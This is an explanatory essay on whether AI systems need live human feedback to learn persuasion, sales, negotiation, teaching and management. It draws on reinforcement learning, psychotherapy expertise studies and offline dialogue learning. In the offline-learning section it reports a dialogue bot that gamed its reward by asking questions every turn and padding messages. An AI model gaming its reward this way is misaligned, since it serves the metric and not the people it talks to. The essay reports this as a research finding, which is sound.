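# Whether AI systems need real people to learn persuasion, negotiation, teaching, sales and management

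## The question and the bottleneck argument

A computer program can check a formal proof or run a piece of code in seconds, but the only way to find out whether a sales pitch works is to make it to a buyer and see whether they buy. Persuasion, negotiation, teaching and management also have to be tested on people. All five are human-facing skills, meaning that their success lies in what another person then believes, does or learns. That person is called the counterpart, and may be a voter, pupil, customer, employee or the other party in a negotiation.

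AI systems have learned from a great deal of writing about these skills, and they can practise against copies of themselves or programs that imitate people. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough or whether a system also needs live interaction, in which a real person responds to what the system has just done. The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress, many of which rest on a capability loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If the loop needs skills that AI systems can learn only through live interaction, part of it has to wait for people to read, think, reply and decide.

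The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it ranks solutions by how good they are. A sale has the first property, since money changes hands or it does not. But sales are slow to check, few checks can run at once, and the results are noisy. A good pitch can fail because the buyer spent the budget last week. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, describes the same requirement in terms of practice. The learner must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. A seller cannot start afresh with a live buyer, who will remember a clumsy opening.

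### Learning from one's own actions

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action or message. A chatbot's policy is the trained model, which assigns probabilities to possible replies based on the conversation so far. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over the long run.

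The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard formal picture. An agent, the learner, faces an environment, which comprises everything outside the agent. At step t the agent observes a state S_t and picks an action A_t. The environment answers with a reward R_{t+1} and a new state S_{t+1}, and so on in a chain: S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2. A single function describes how the environment behaves:

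p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to the new state s′ and the reward r.

In a human-facing skill, the counterpart is the most important part of the environment. In a sale, the seller's action is a message, the new state is the conversation with the buyer's answer added, and the reward is the sale, if there is one. A person produces the response, whereas for a proof a program can compute it. Under the chapter's rule, whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. The buyer's answer therefore belongs there, because the seller can influence it but cannot set it.

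People are awkward to treat as environments in this formalism. The state is supposed to include everything in the past interaction that affects the future, but a transcript leaves out some of it, such as the buyer's mood or what a colleague said about the product over lunch. Steps in the formalism also have no fixed length, so a proof checker's instant verdict and a purchasing committee's three-week silence each count as one step. The formalism therefore doesn't specify how long learning takes in real time, which is what the bottleneck argument is about.

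A system learns on-policy when it learns from the results of its own current behaviour, and off-policy when it learns from the results of behaviour by another system, a person or an earlier version of itself. For language models, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* defines on-policy training as sampling outputs from the learning model itself and assigning them a reward, and off-policy training as having the model imitate outputs from an external source. A sales trainee learns on-policy by making fifty calls and noting which end in a sale, and off-policy by studying recordings of the firm's best seller.

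Off-policy data can show how a new policy would do only if the recorded seller at least occasionally did what the new policy would do. Suppose the seller opened with the price in one call out of ten, and the new policy always opens that way. An analyst can estimate the new policy's results by giving each of those calls a weight of ten and the rest a weight of zero. If the seller had never opened with the price, there would be no calls to weight. The weights also multiply from one message to the next. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten successive messages, that conversation gets a weight of 2^10, or 1,024, and the estimate may depend almost entirely on how a few conversations happened to turn out.

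Imitation also causes distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. A system that copies an expert seller sees the conversations that expert sellers get into. If it then makes a small mistake and the buyer turns suspicious, it is in a conversation the expert would never have reached. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem, which it calls exposure bias, in models that train on a teacher model's fixed outputs. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) attributes the problem to the fact that an imitating agent does not interact with its environment during training, so it never observes the outcomes of its own actions.

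The remedies in these two papers use no live person. In the first, the student model writes its own outputs and the teacher model scores them piece by piece. In the second, the agent tries its own actions and learns from the states that follow, even where no reward is available. So a model can get feedback on its own actions without people, but this does not settle whether it needs people when the next state is a person's reply. Live contact also does not guarantee a usable reward. *Echo* (2026) points out that agents working in open-ended settings gather large amounts of experience but have no automatic way to judge whether an action met the real goal. An agent that drafts a proposal sees the document change, but cannot learn from that change whether the proposal was any good.

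### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the general case that AI systems must learn from the consequences of their actions. It divides the field's history into three eras. In the era of simulation, systems mastered backgammon, Go and poker through reinforcement learning in simulators with clear rewards, but never progressed from closed problems to open-ended ones. In the era of human data, language models gained enormous breadth by imitating human writing and learning from human ratings, but lost the earlier systems' ability to discover things for themselves. The era of experience, which the essay presents as imminent, is meant to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

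The essay's central distinction is between two kinds of reward. When an expert reads a lesson plan and marks it as good, Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, because the expert judges the lesson before anyone has seen its effect. A pupil's exam result is a grounded reward, because it measures an effect. They argue that training on prejudgement usually limits performance, since the system cannot discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate. They think grounded signals are plentiful, and their long list of examples includes profit, sales and exam results.

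Grounded feedback can come from people. A user who says a cake tasted good is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe without trying it is guessing at one. According to a footnote, a dog learns entirely from experience, though that experience includes its dealings with humans. By this standard, a customer's decision to buy counts as experience just as much as a thermometer reading does.

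Silver and Sutton also do not require a live person for every practice attempt. They propose that agents build a world model, which learns to predict the results of actions, possibly including future dialogue with the user. The agent uses these predictions to plan and corrects them through continued contact with the world. They also sketch a scheme in which users' feedback adjusts how the reward combines signals from the environment, so that a small amount of human data supports a large amount of autonomous learning.

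Two passages limit how far Silver and Sutton's essay supports an argument about human-facing skills. They grant that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human capabilities "to a competent level", and they argue for experience mainly as a way to go beyond that. Their case therefore bears more on a negotiator better than any human than on a competent one. They also say that real-world time may act as "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement, but they are referring to physical experience, and their example is a drug trial. Extending the claim to conversations would require a separate argument.

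### What people supply, and when

The statement that AI needs people in order to learn persuasion can mean several things, and writers often run them together.

The claim that AI systems need real people can mean that people had to produce the data at some time. This is plainly true of language models, but it does little to limit how fast AI systems can learn. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years. By Silver and Sutton's account, it then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, so it did not have to wait for people to write more.

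The claim that AI systems need real people can mean that people must respond to the particular system while it learns. Every improvement would then depend on the supply of human attention. The bottleneck argument depends on this version of the claim, and evidence that AI systems learned from human writing does not show that it is true.

Or it can mean only that people must check the finished skill, as when a company tries a new sales agent on a few hundred customers before releasing it. That delays each release only once. But the delays add up if developers have no other way to tell better from worse. Reed (2026) makes this point in *The Goodhart Singularity* with the example of an AI that is trying to improve its successor's ability to win the US presidency and has only a test score to go by. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. If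 only voters or customers can show whether a change helped, every change needs its own trial, and developers again need people throughout training.

Learning time also differs from use time. The bottleneck argument is about learning time, which is how long a system takes to acquire a skill. Use time is how long the system takes each time it exercises the skill. Even a flawless negotiator has to wait for the other side to consult its lawyers. Every copy of a system can share a skill once one copy has learned it, but the wait recurs with each deal. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that even people who expect very fast progress accept delays of this sort, such as an AI that might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing. By Amdahl's law, the part of a process that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole, so use time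 could hold back the capability loop even if every human-facing skill were easy to learn.

### The argument in steps

Reed gives a broad version of the argument. He accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but denies that automated AI research will quickly yield a system superior to people in every domain. AI systems become good at what they get to practise, he argues; for most tasks the data to practise on does not exist; nobody can simulate it; and so the only source is "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". His examples range from curing Alzheimer's disease to designing drones. Narrowed to dealings with people, and aimed at the capability loop itself, the argument has five premises:

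1. A human-facing skill requires feedback on one's own actions.
2. Recorded logs, meaning stored conversations between people or between people and an earlier system, do not supply that feedback.
3. Self-play, in which a system practises against copies or versions of itself, does not supply it, and neither do simulated people.
4. Live interaction, the one source left, cannot go fast enough or run in parallel enough to remove the delay.
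5. The capability loop needs these skills.

The conclusion is that the loop runs at human speed.

The premise about feedback usually rests on Silver and Sutton's essay and the work on imitation. On recorded material, Reed observes that for most tasks the training text contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone doing the task. He compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. The blog Wyclif's Dust makes a related point about tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily put into words. It says that negotiation, sales and management are among the skills that rely heavily on such knowledge, and that text probably doesn't capture much of it, though it acknowledges that a reader of an internet forum does pick up the forum's culture.

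Reed argues against simulation using an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He says the evidence that a product is good comes from millions of people revealing their preferences through their actions. That information doesn't exist until they act, so even a very intelligent simulator has nothing to copy. As an example, he describes spending weeks planning every round of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, only to find that by about the fifth minute his model of how the game will go has almost no predictive value.

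*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case that live learning is slow. They compare AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play in a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle because safety limited how far each round could exceed the last. They expect fast parallel learning to be difficult in organisations too. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so a system may have to learn separately in each one; privacy restricts data sharing; and societies will not allow experiments on people to scale up quickly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra summarises the worry as two delays: developers must wait for the data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while the system works out its faults.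 This general argument leaves open how many conversations a company could run at once, which can be calculated.

Of the argument's premises, these writers give the least support to the one about the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on it, since they say their argument about AI's slow impact would hold even if progress in AI methods could speed up without limit. Reed's essay, too, is mostly about how much later other abilities will arrive once AI research is automated. He goes further in Transformer's article, where he says the need for data will slow the research itself. The article lists skills within AI research that take real-world experience, from writing clean code to coordinating dozens of research agendas at once. Some of these skills, but not all, are human-facing.

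### Which premises would have to fail

The argument needs all five premises, but what follows from a failure depends on where it occurs.

The argument would fail at its first step if ability gained in mathematics, code and games carried over to dealing with people, because AI systems would then not need feedback on their own actions. It would fail at the third if simulated people were realistic enough to practise on. In the exchange with Cotra, Narayanan says that either substantial generalisation from games to open-ended tasks or truly convincing simulations would count strongly against the idea of a speed limit.

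Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a different objection. It expects automated research to produce a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a human does. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, it notes, but the algorithm that learned chess can also learn Go, so a good learning algorithm found inside a data centre should work outside it. It proposes collecting data by having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give about 300 years of experience per job. Because these recordings show other people's actions, the proposal assumes, for human-facing work, either that recorded logs can do what the second premise denies or that an efficient learner needs so little live practice afterwards that the delay hardly matters. In the latter case, the first three premises could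 all be true and the fourth would still be false, because learning would take months rather than the years sceptics expect. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a learner in isolation, since choosing between two learning algorithms requires testing them on a varied set of real problems.

If the loop does not need human-facing skills, the conclusion fails even if the rest of the argument is correct. AI systems might remain mediocre sellers and managers for years while AI research ran at machine speed. Forethought expects something close to this, with rapid gains in AI research first, possibly much slower gains in work unlike AI research, and then a period in which the improved systems learn the rest of the economy's jobs from data about those jobs.

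The premises don't have to hold for every skill. Simulated practice might be enough for learning persuasion but useless for learning management. The loop would run at human speed if even one skill it requires satisfied the first four premises, because it would have to wait for that skill. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show either that AI research requires no human-facing skills or that at least one premise fails for each one it requires.

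## How people learn social skills

The bottleneck argument assumes that learning a human-facing skill requires feedback on one's own actions. Most of the evidence about this comes from studying people, many of whom spend their whole careers treating, teaching or questioning others. Psychologists who measured what these people learn from their work often found that it was very little.

### Kind and wicked environments

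The psychologist Robin Hogarth divides the environments in which people learn into kind and wicked ones. In kind environments, people get plentiful, accurate feedback that ties each outcome to the action or judgement behind it, while in wicked ones the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives the example of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who had a reputation for spotting typhoid in its early stages. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease, and his unwashed hands carried typhoid from one patient to the next. His predictions therefore always came true, and seeing more patients would only have made him more confident in them.

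Hogarth and colleagues distinguish kind from wicked learning environments by comparing the setting in which a person learns something with the setting in which the person uses it. The environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically, in which case a larger sample may not help. For example, a personnel manager who hires only the high scorers on a test never finds out how the low scorers would have done. If the firm also gives its new hires excellent mentors, they will do well partly because of the mentors, and the test will look better than it is.

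Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), reached a similar view from opposite starting points. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he understood each one, but then learned from the training school that the assessments predicted almost nothing. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. For example, some nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect an infection before the blood test does. But nobody can use public cues to predict the price of a single share, because the price already reflects them. In both settings,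 an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgment is right.

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review in which James Shanteau sorted professions by whether their experienced members perform well. Chess masters, test pilots, livestock judges and accountants performed well. Five of the seven occupations he listed as performing poorly largely involve judging people: clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and personnel selectors.

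Influencing people is a different skill from judging them, and some of the feedback on it is fast. A therapist sees at once whether a question got the patient talking, but may never hear how the patient is a year later. Kahneman argues that psychotherapists and other professionals become overconfident because they get ample feedback on the short-term parts of their work, while feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous.

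### What years of practice change

*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed 170 therapists at the counselling centre of a large American university for an average of 4.7 years and a maximum of almost 18. Before every session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily functioning, and therapists could see the scores during treatment. The 6,591 patients in the analysis improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as patients in clinical trials.

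But the therapists' average effect on patients shrank by 0.012 standard deviations a year, which means about one fewer success for every 148 patients. The decline remained when the researchers allowed for the severity of patients' problems, the length of treatment, caseloads, and the therapists' age and earlier experience. Therapists did become slightly better at keeping patients. With each year of experience, the odds that a patient left after one or two sessions fell by about 2 per cent. That fits Kahneman's distinction, since a therapist soon notices when a patient stops coming. However, the improvement was not statistically significant when the researchers measured experience in patients seen instead of years.

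Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the analysis on other therapists and again found largely no link between experience and outcome. However, outcomes may depend so heavily on the patient that a real gain in skill would barely show. In Goldberg's data, the choice of therapist explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in patients' improvement. But the researchers correctly point out that the therapists could still have improved as a group, and they did not. About 39 per cent had an individual upward trend, but half the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, so chance probably produced many of those trends.

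The results bear on a dispute that began when Tracey, Wampold and colleagues concluded in *Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2014) that psychotherapy could reasonably be called a profession without expertise, by which they meant that therapists do not improve with time in practice. Critics took offence. In their reply, *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2015), Tracey and colleagues granted that some individual therapists may be experts, but said the only proper test is whether clients get better. They rejected a proposal by Shanteau and a co-author to count therapists as experts if they follow the profession's own standards, since, as the proposers had noted, an astrologer can follow the standards of astrology without predicting anything.

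Tracey and colleagues also thought therapists lacked good information about their results. Few therapists collect good measurements of their clients' progress, and very few learn how clients are doing six months after treatment ends. The therapists in Goldberg's study had measurements from every session but still did not improve. Tracey and colleagues therefore call outcome feedback necessary but not sufficient for improvement. They say that therapists who receive it get better results with their current clients, but that nobody had shown it makes a therapist better over the years.

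Experience does not seem to improve lie detection, which matters in negotiation and management. Bond and DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), pooled studies in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. People who assess credibility for a living do no better, according to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011).

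Lies are hard to detect partly because the cues are weak. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs of lying, and most have no connection with it. Feedback is also poor, because an investigator who believes a good liar seldom finds out. Hogarth calls learning environments like this "wicked". *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) points out that experimenters usually make half the statements false, which affects judges' accuracy. If nine statements in ten were true, the same judges would be right about 60 per cent of the time, whereas believing every statement would make them right 90 per cent of the time.

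Teachers learn from experience, at least at first. Economists measure this by following teachers from year to year and comparing their pupils' test scores, adjusted for the pupils' earlier scores. Jonah Rockoff's *The Impact of Individual Teachers on Student Achievement* (2004) is an early example. These studies generally find that teachers improve quickly in their first few years and more slowly afterwards, though John Papay and Matthew Kraft argued in 2015 that the later gains are larger than earlier work had suggested. Unlike a therapist, a new teacher sees a whole class react to each explanation and teaches the same lesson again the next year. However, yearly tests miss effects that appear only in pupils' later courses.

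### Why experience teaches so little

Delay is the most obvious obstacle, but a prompt result can also mislead. A negotiator who closes a deal knows the price but not what the other side would have paid. Hogarth and colleagues note that a manager sees when an employee falls short, but not how much more the employee could have done when the work got finished. They also describe the hot-stove effect, in which someone tries a new approach, gets a bad result and never tries it again. If the bad result was a fluke, the person has no later result to correct the impression. Other people could correct it, but they are often too polite or have already left. A client who found a session useless may thank the therapist and not book another.

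Luck also makes it hard for a therapist to learn anything from comparing patients, because patients in Goldberg's study varied so much in how far they improved. If a new technique added 0.2 standard deviations to the average improvement, a therapist would have to treat about 470 patients with it and another 470 with the old one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Therapists in the study saw an average of 39 patients.

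Some of these obstacles would be smaller for an AI system. Many copies could pool their cases, which would reduce the effect of luck. If the copies also chose between techniques at random, they would learn how well each technique works on average, which no single case can show. They would still have to wait for outcomes that are slow to appear.

### What does help

Psychologists who study expert performers distinguish ordinary experience from deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to improve one part of performance through repetition and gradual correction. A therapist who sees another client gains experience, but can also practice deliberately, without the client present, by replaying the recording of a session that went wrong and rehearsing a better reply.

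*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Development of Highly Effective Psychotherapists* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) compared how British therapists said they spent their time outside sessions with how well their clients progressed. Clients did better with therapists who spent more time improving their therapeutic skills, but years of experience did not predict client progress. Only 17 therapists answered, all of them volunteers estimating their own hours, and therapists who practise more may get better results for other reasons.

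Goldberg and others then studied a Canadian agency that had built its work around feedback and practice. *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement* (2016) covers 153 therapists and 5,128 patients over seven years. The agency tracked outcomes, had therapists rehearse and evaluate plans for improvement, used training sessions to discuss patients who were not progressing, and brought in an outside consultant for two hours a month. Its therapists improved with experience, unlike those at the university centre. Because the study covered only one agency and had no comparison group, it cannot show which of these measures, if any, caused the improvement. An article in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, warns therapists that any gains from such efforts will be small, slow and uncertain, and will not raise their pay.

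Some training works without any feedback on the learner's own attempts. In a 1999 experiment on negotiation, Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner gave management students two written cases that both used a contingent contract, a deal whose terms depend on a future event about which the parties disagree. If a seller expects high sales and a buyer doubts it, they can tie the price to the sales figures. Some students compared the two cases, while others studied each one separately. When the students later negotiated with one another, those who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use a contingent contract. The experiment tested a single technique in a classroom exercise, so it does not show that people can learn to negotiate just by reading. But it does count against the strictest form of the premise, that no part of a human-facing skill can be learned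 without feedback on one's own actions.

Tacit knowledge can sometimes be taught too. The neonatal nurses could not at first explain how they recognised infections. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified cues they relied on, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The researchers then built a training programme for new nurses around these cues. Kahneman and Klein describe this as typical of Klein's field, which tries to work out what experts respond to so that others can learn it.

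### Rehearsal with simulated clients

Medical schools have long had students practise on standardized patients, who are actors trained to play patients. Reviews that combine many studies find that this improves students' communication and confidence. Actors are expensive, however, and researchers at Stanford University have tried using language models instead. In CARE, their system for training counsellors, one model plays a client, and a second points out strengths and missed opportunities in the trainee's messages and suggests other replies.

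Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026) explains that an unprompted language model makes a poor simulated client for a trainee because it is too agreeable and reveals its troubles too readily. Experienced therapists therefore helped write rules for each character, such as showing scepticism about seeking help or hesitating over suggested solutions. The system checks each reply against these rules and replaces any reply that breaks one. For the commenting model, the team took Llama 2, an older and fairly small language model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it further on conversations that therapy supervisors had annotated.

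Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested CARE on 94 novice counsellors. Each had a ten-minute text conversation with one simulated client, practised for twenty minutes with a second, and then had another ten-minute conversation with a third. Only a random half received the AI's comments while practising. Programs trained on experts' annotations then measured the share of each person's messages that used a skill well.

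| Change from first to last conversation, in percentage points | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Messages showing strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 (not significant) |
| Messages reflecting back what the client had said | +1.4 (not significant) | +3.7 |
| Messages asking good questions | +2.4 (not significant) | +6.6 |
| Messages making poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 (not significant) |

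The two groups differed most clearly in empathy, where they ended up 15 points apart, or 0.72 standard deviations. They did not differ significantly on the other three skills. The changes within each group are harder to interpret because the client in the last conversation was a different character from the client in the first.

Louie and colleagues offer an explanation for the pattern. The simulated clients had instructions to resist advice, so trainees in both groups saw their suggestions fail and made fewer bad ones. But the clients responded in much the same way to empathetic and cold messages, so trainees who had only those replies to learn from had no reason to stay empathetic, and they became less so. As their empathy fell, they also became more confident in their listening skills. Nearly all the participants had rated the clients as authentic, with average scores above 6 out of 7,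 so a simulated person can evidently seem real to trainees without responding to the skill they most need to learn.

The trial measured the trainees' skills on simulated clients, minutes after the training, so it does not show whether the gains last or help real clients. It also had no group that went without practice. Louie told Stanford HAI that such systems should not replace practice with peers or feedback from human supervisors.

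For people, then, live contact and useful feedback are separate. Goldberg's therapists had thousands of real patients and did not improve, while twenty minutes with a program changed how Louie's trainees listened. The premise that skill needs feedback mostly holds, but the feedback need not come from the person the skill will eventually be used on. A supervisor, or a model that has learned from supervisors, can supply some of it.

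### What people bring to the practice

A defender of the bottleneck argument can reply that each trainee had spent decades among other people before opening CARE, and had whatever abilities evolution provides for reading faces and guessing intentions. Kahneman and Klein remark that anyone can hear tension in a familiar voice on the phone. Twenty minutes of rehearsal may only have redirected an ability that trainees had already built through years of live interaction, which an AI system has not had.

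The studies described here do not show that rehearsal could replace all live contact, even for humans. They all involved adults, and no experiment has raised people without live company to test whether simulated company could take its place.

It is less clear that an AI system lacks a foundation of its own. CARE provides some evidence that it does not, because language models played both of the roles that require social understanding. Text alone did not make a model a suitable client, but written rules and annotated transcripts from experts filled the gap without years of live conversation by the model. The commenting model, trained on such transcripts, detected missing empathy well enough to change what people did. This is a narrow result in text-based counselling, and much of what people learn in childhood concerns voices, faces and timing, which a transcript leaves out.

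A human upbringing helps more with some skills than with others. Adults are only slightly better than chance at catching liars, so an AI system loses little there by lacking a human upbringing. Where an upbringing does help, it probably reduces the number of new examples a learner needs. If an AI system starts from a weaker foundation, it will need more practice than Louie's trainees did. That practice would take human time only if recordings and simulations could not supply it.

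## Learning from recorded conversations

Companies store millions of sales calls and support chats, and a model can train on them without waiting for new conversations. According to the second premise of the bottleneck argument, such logs cannot replace feedback on the model's own actions. Whether that is true depends on what the logs contain and how much the model's behavior differs from that of the recorded speakers.

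### What a log contains and leaves out

A conversation log records what each person said, in order, and sometimes the outcome. Researchers have built small public collections that include the outcome. In PersuasionForGood, which *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (2025) uses, one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children, and each of the 1,017 dialogues includes the amount given. In CaSiNo, pairs of people play campers dividing up food, water and firewood. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI and Marshmallows* (2021), it has over a thousand negotiations and records each player's points, how satisfied they were with the deal and how much their opponent liked them.

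Conversation logs don't show what would have happened if someone had said something else. If a buyer turns down a discount, the transcript does not show whether free delivery would have worked. Transcripts also omit tone of voice and usually the reason for a choice, and these omissions can badly mislead a model. If sellers offer discounts mostly to buyers who sound ready to hang up, discounts will appear in many failed sales, and a model trained on the transcripts may learn to avoid them. More transcripts of the same kind would not correct the error. The problem is smaller in text chats, where the log contains most of the information the original speaker had.

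### Imitation

The simplest way to use recorded conversations is to train a model to predict every next message, whoever wrote it. The model learns how such conversations usually go, including their mistakes. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-2, an early language model, and haggling dialogues based on 6,682 real advertisements from the website Craigslist. Acting as the seller, the model reached a deal with simulated buyers only 32.9 per cent of the time. It could produce haggling talk without serving the seller's interests. In one conversation, a person asked to rent a $3,395 flat for $3,000, and the model offered it for $2,200.

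A developer can instead keep only the conversations that ended well and train the model to imitate them. This helps if the speaker caused the success, but some buyers had already decided to buy before the call. Easy customers are therefore over-represented among successful sales, and the training data contains few examples of a seller persuading a reluctant one. The filter also discards good moves from failed conversations and keeps bad moves from successful ones.

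### Estimating the value of a different policy

Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a better policy than the recorded one without holding any new conversations. One way to judge a candidate policy is importance weighting, which counts each logged conversation more heavily the more likely the new policy would have been to produce it. For a conversation of T turns the weight is

w = [π_new(a_1 | h_1) / π_old(a_1 | h_1)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_T) / π_old(a_T | h_T)]

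Here h_t is the conversation up to turn t, a_t is the message the recorded seller sent, and each fraction compares the new policy's probability of sending it with the old policy's. The analyst multiplies each conversation's result R_i by its weight w_i and averages over all N conversations:

estimated value of the new policy = (w_1 R_1 + … + w_N R_N) / N

The probability of a whole conversation is the seller's probabilities multiplied by the buyer's. The buyer's probabilities are the same whichever policy produced the seller's messages, so they cancel out of the weight, and the method needs no model of how buyers think.

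Because the fractions are multiplied together, a few conversations can dominate the estimate. In the earlier example, the weight of 1,024 comes from a ten-turn sales conversation in which the old policy chose between two moves by tossing a coin and the new policy would always make the first. A conversation gets that weight only if it uses the first move on every turn, and otherwise its weight is zero. About one conversation in 1,024 does this, so only about ten in a log of 10,000 count toward the estimate. If a fifth of those ended in a sale, the estimate depends on two sales.

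If the new policy makes the first move 60 per cent of the time, the weights run from about 0.1 to 6. By the usual rule of thumb, the 10,000 conversations then give about as much information as 6,800 held with the new policy itself. The same log can therefore be good evidence about a small change but almost none about a new style of selling. When the sellers are human, nobody knows how likely they were to say exactly those words, so the analyst also has to estimate that probability.

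Systems that learn from dialogue often use a value function instead. This is a model, Q(s, a), that predicts the total reward if the agent sends message a at point s in the conversation and chooses well from then on. Training moves its predictions towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

averaged over the replies that might follow. Here r is any immediate reward, s′ is the conversation after the reply, the maximum is over possible next messages a′, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. In a sale the reward comes at the end, and the equation passes it back turn by turn. The system can then join a good opening from one conversation to a good close from another, even if no recorded seller managed both.

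Taking the highest prediction among possible messages can mislead a system that learns from a log. Its predictions for messages that nobody in the log sent are guesses, and the highest prediction may be one that is much too high. A system learning live would send the overrated message, get a poor response and lower its estimate, but the log contains no response to correct the error.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, showed that learning from recorded conversations can go badly wrong. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, then used them to train new bots to elicit signs of enjoyment, such as cheerful replies, long conversations and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the bots for asking questions. A bot trained with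 ordinary value learning asked a question at every turn and padded every message to the maximum length with phrases like "where did you say to me?"

To fix this, they added a penalty that grows as the bot's word choices diverge from those of a language model trained beforehand on ordinary dialogue. When people chatted with the new bots, those trained with the penalty scored about 14 points out of 35, compared with 11 or 12 for those trained without it. But people rated them no higher than the language model the bots had started from. The penalty prevents nonsense by keeping the bot close to familiar speech, but this also limits how much it can discover.

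### Experiments with offline learning

In Verma and colleagues' full system, GPT-2 suggested five replies, a separate step drew five possible prices at random, and a value function trained on the haggling log chose among the combinations. Its best version closed 88.7 per cent of deals with the simulated buyers. Counting failed deals as zero, it earned an average of 67 per cent of the asking price, while plain imitation earned 21 per cent. An older system that had practised against a simulated buyer earned about as much as the best version. The 16 people who bargained with the new system rated only the quality of the conversation, so the study does not show that it gets better prices from people.

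Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, compared three ways of learning from the same conversations: imitating all of them, imitating only the successful ones, and offline reinforcement learning. A language model invented the conversations. It wrote descriptions of different people, then successful and failed dialogues with each, and revised any in which the person revealed too much too soon. The researchers trained small agents on these dialogues and tested them by posing as difficult users. Twelve people read the test dialogues and rated how well each agent did its job on a five-point scale. For teaching, the agent that imitated everything scored 2.4, the one that imitated successes scored 2.1, and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 3.9. For travel advice, the scores were 1.4, 1.6 and 3.8. When a user objected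 to the cost of a suggestion, only the reinforcement learning agent offered something cheaper. The test was small, and the researchers chose situations that would expose the weaknesses of imitation.

A later paper, *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024), tries to estimate how a recorded conversation would have gone if one speaker had said something else. A language model reads the finished conversation, finds a weak message and writes a better one. It can use the other person's reaction, which the original speaker couldn't know in advance. A second model continues the conversation from the new message, a third scores the ending, and offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on the real and rewritten conversations together. In a study with real users, these agents did better at emotional support and at asking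 for donations than agents trained only on the real conversations.

The reply to a rewritten message is still a prediction. The researchers found that ordinary language models predicted replies that were too agreeable, so they trained the second model on the logs, in effect making it a user simulator. They also trained a version on the worst quarter of the conversations to represent people who are hard to persuade. The method can therefore go beyond the logs only to the extent that it predicts people's replies correctly.

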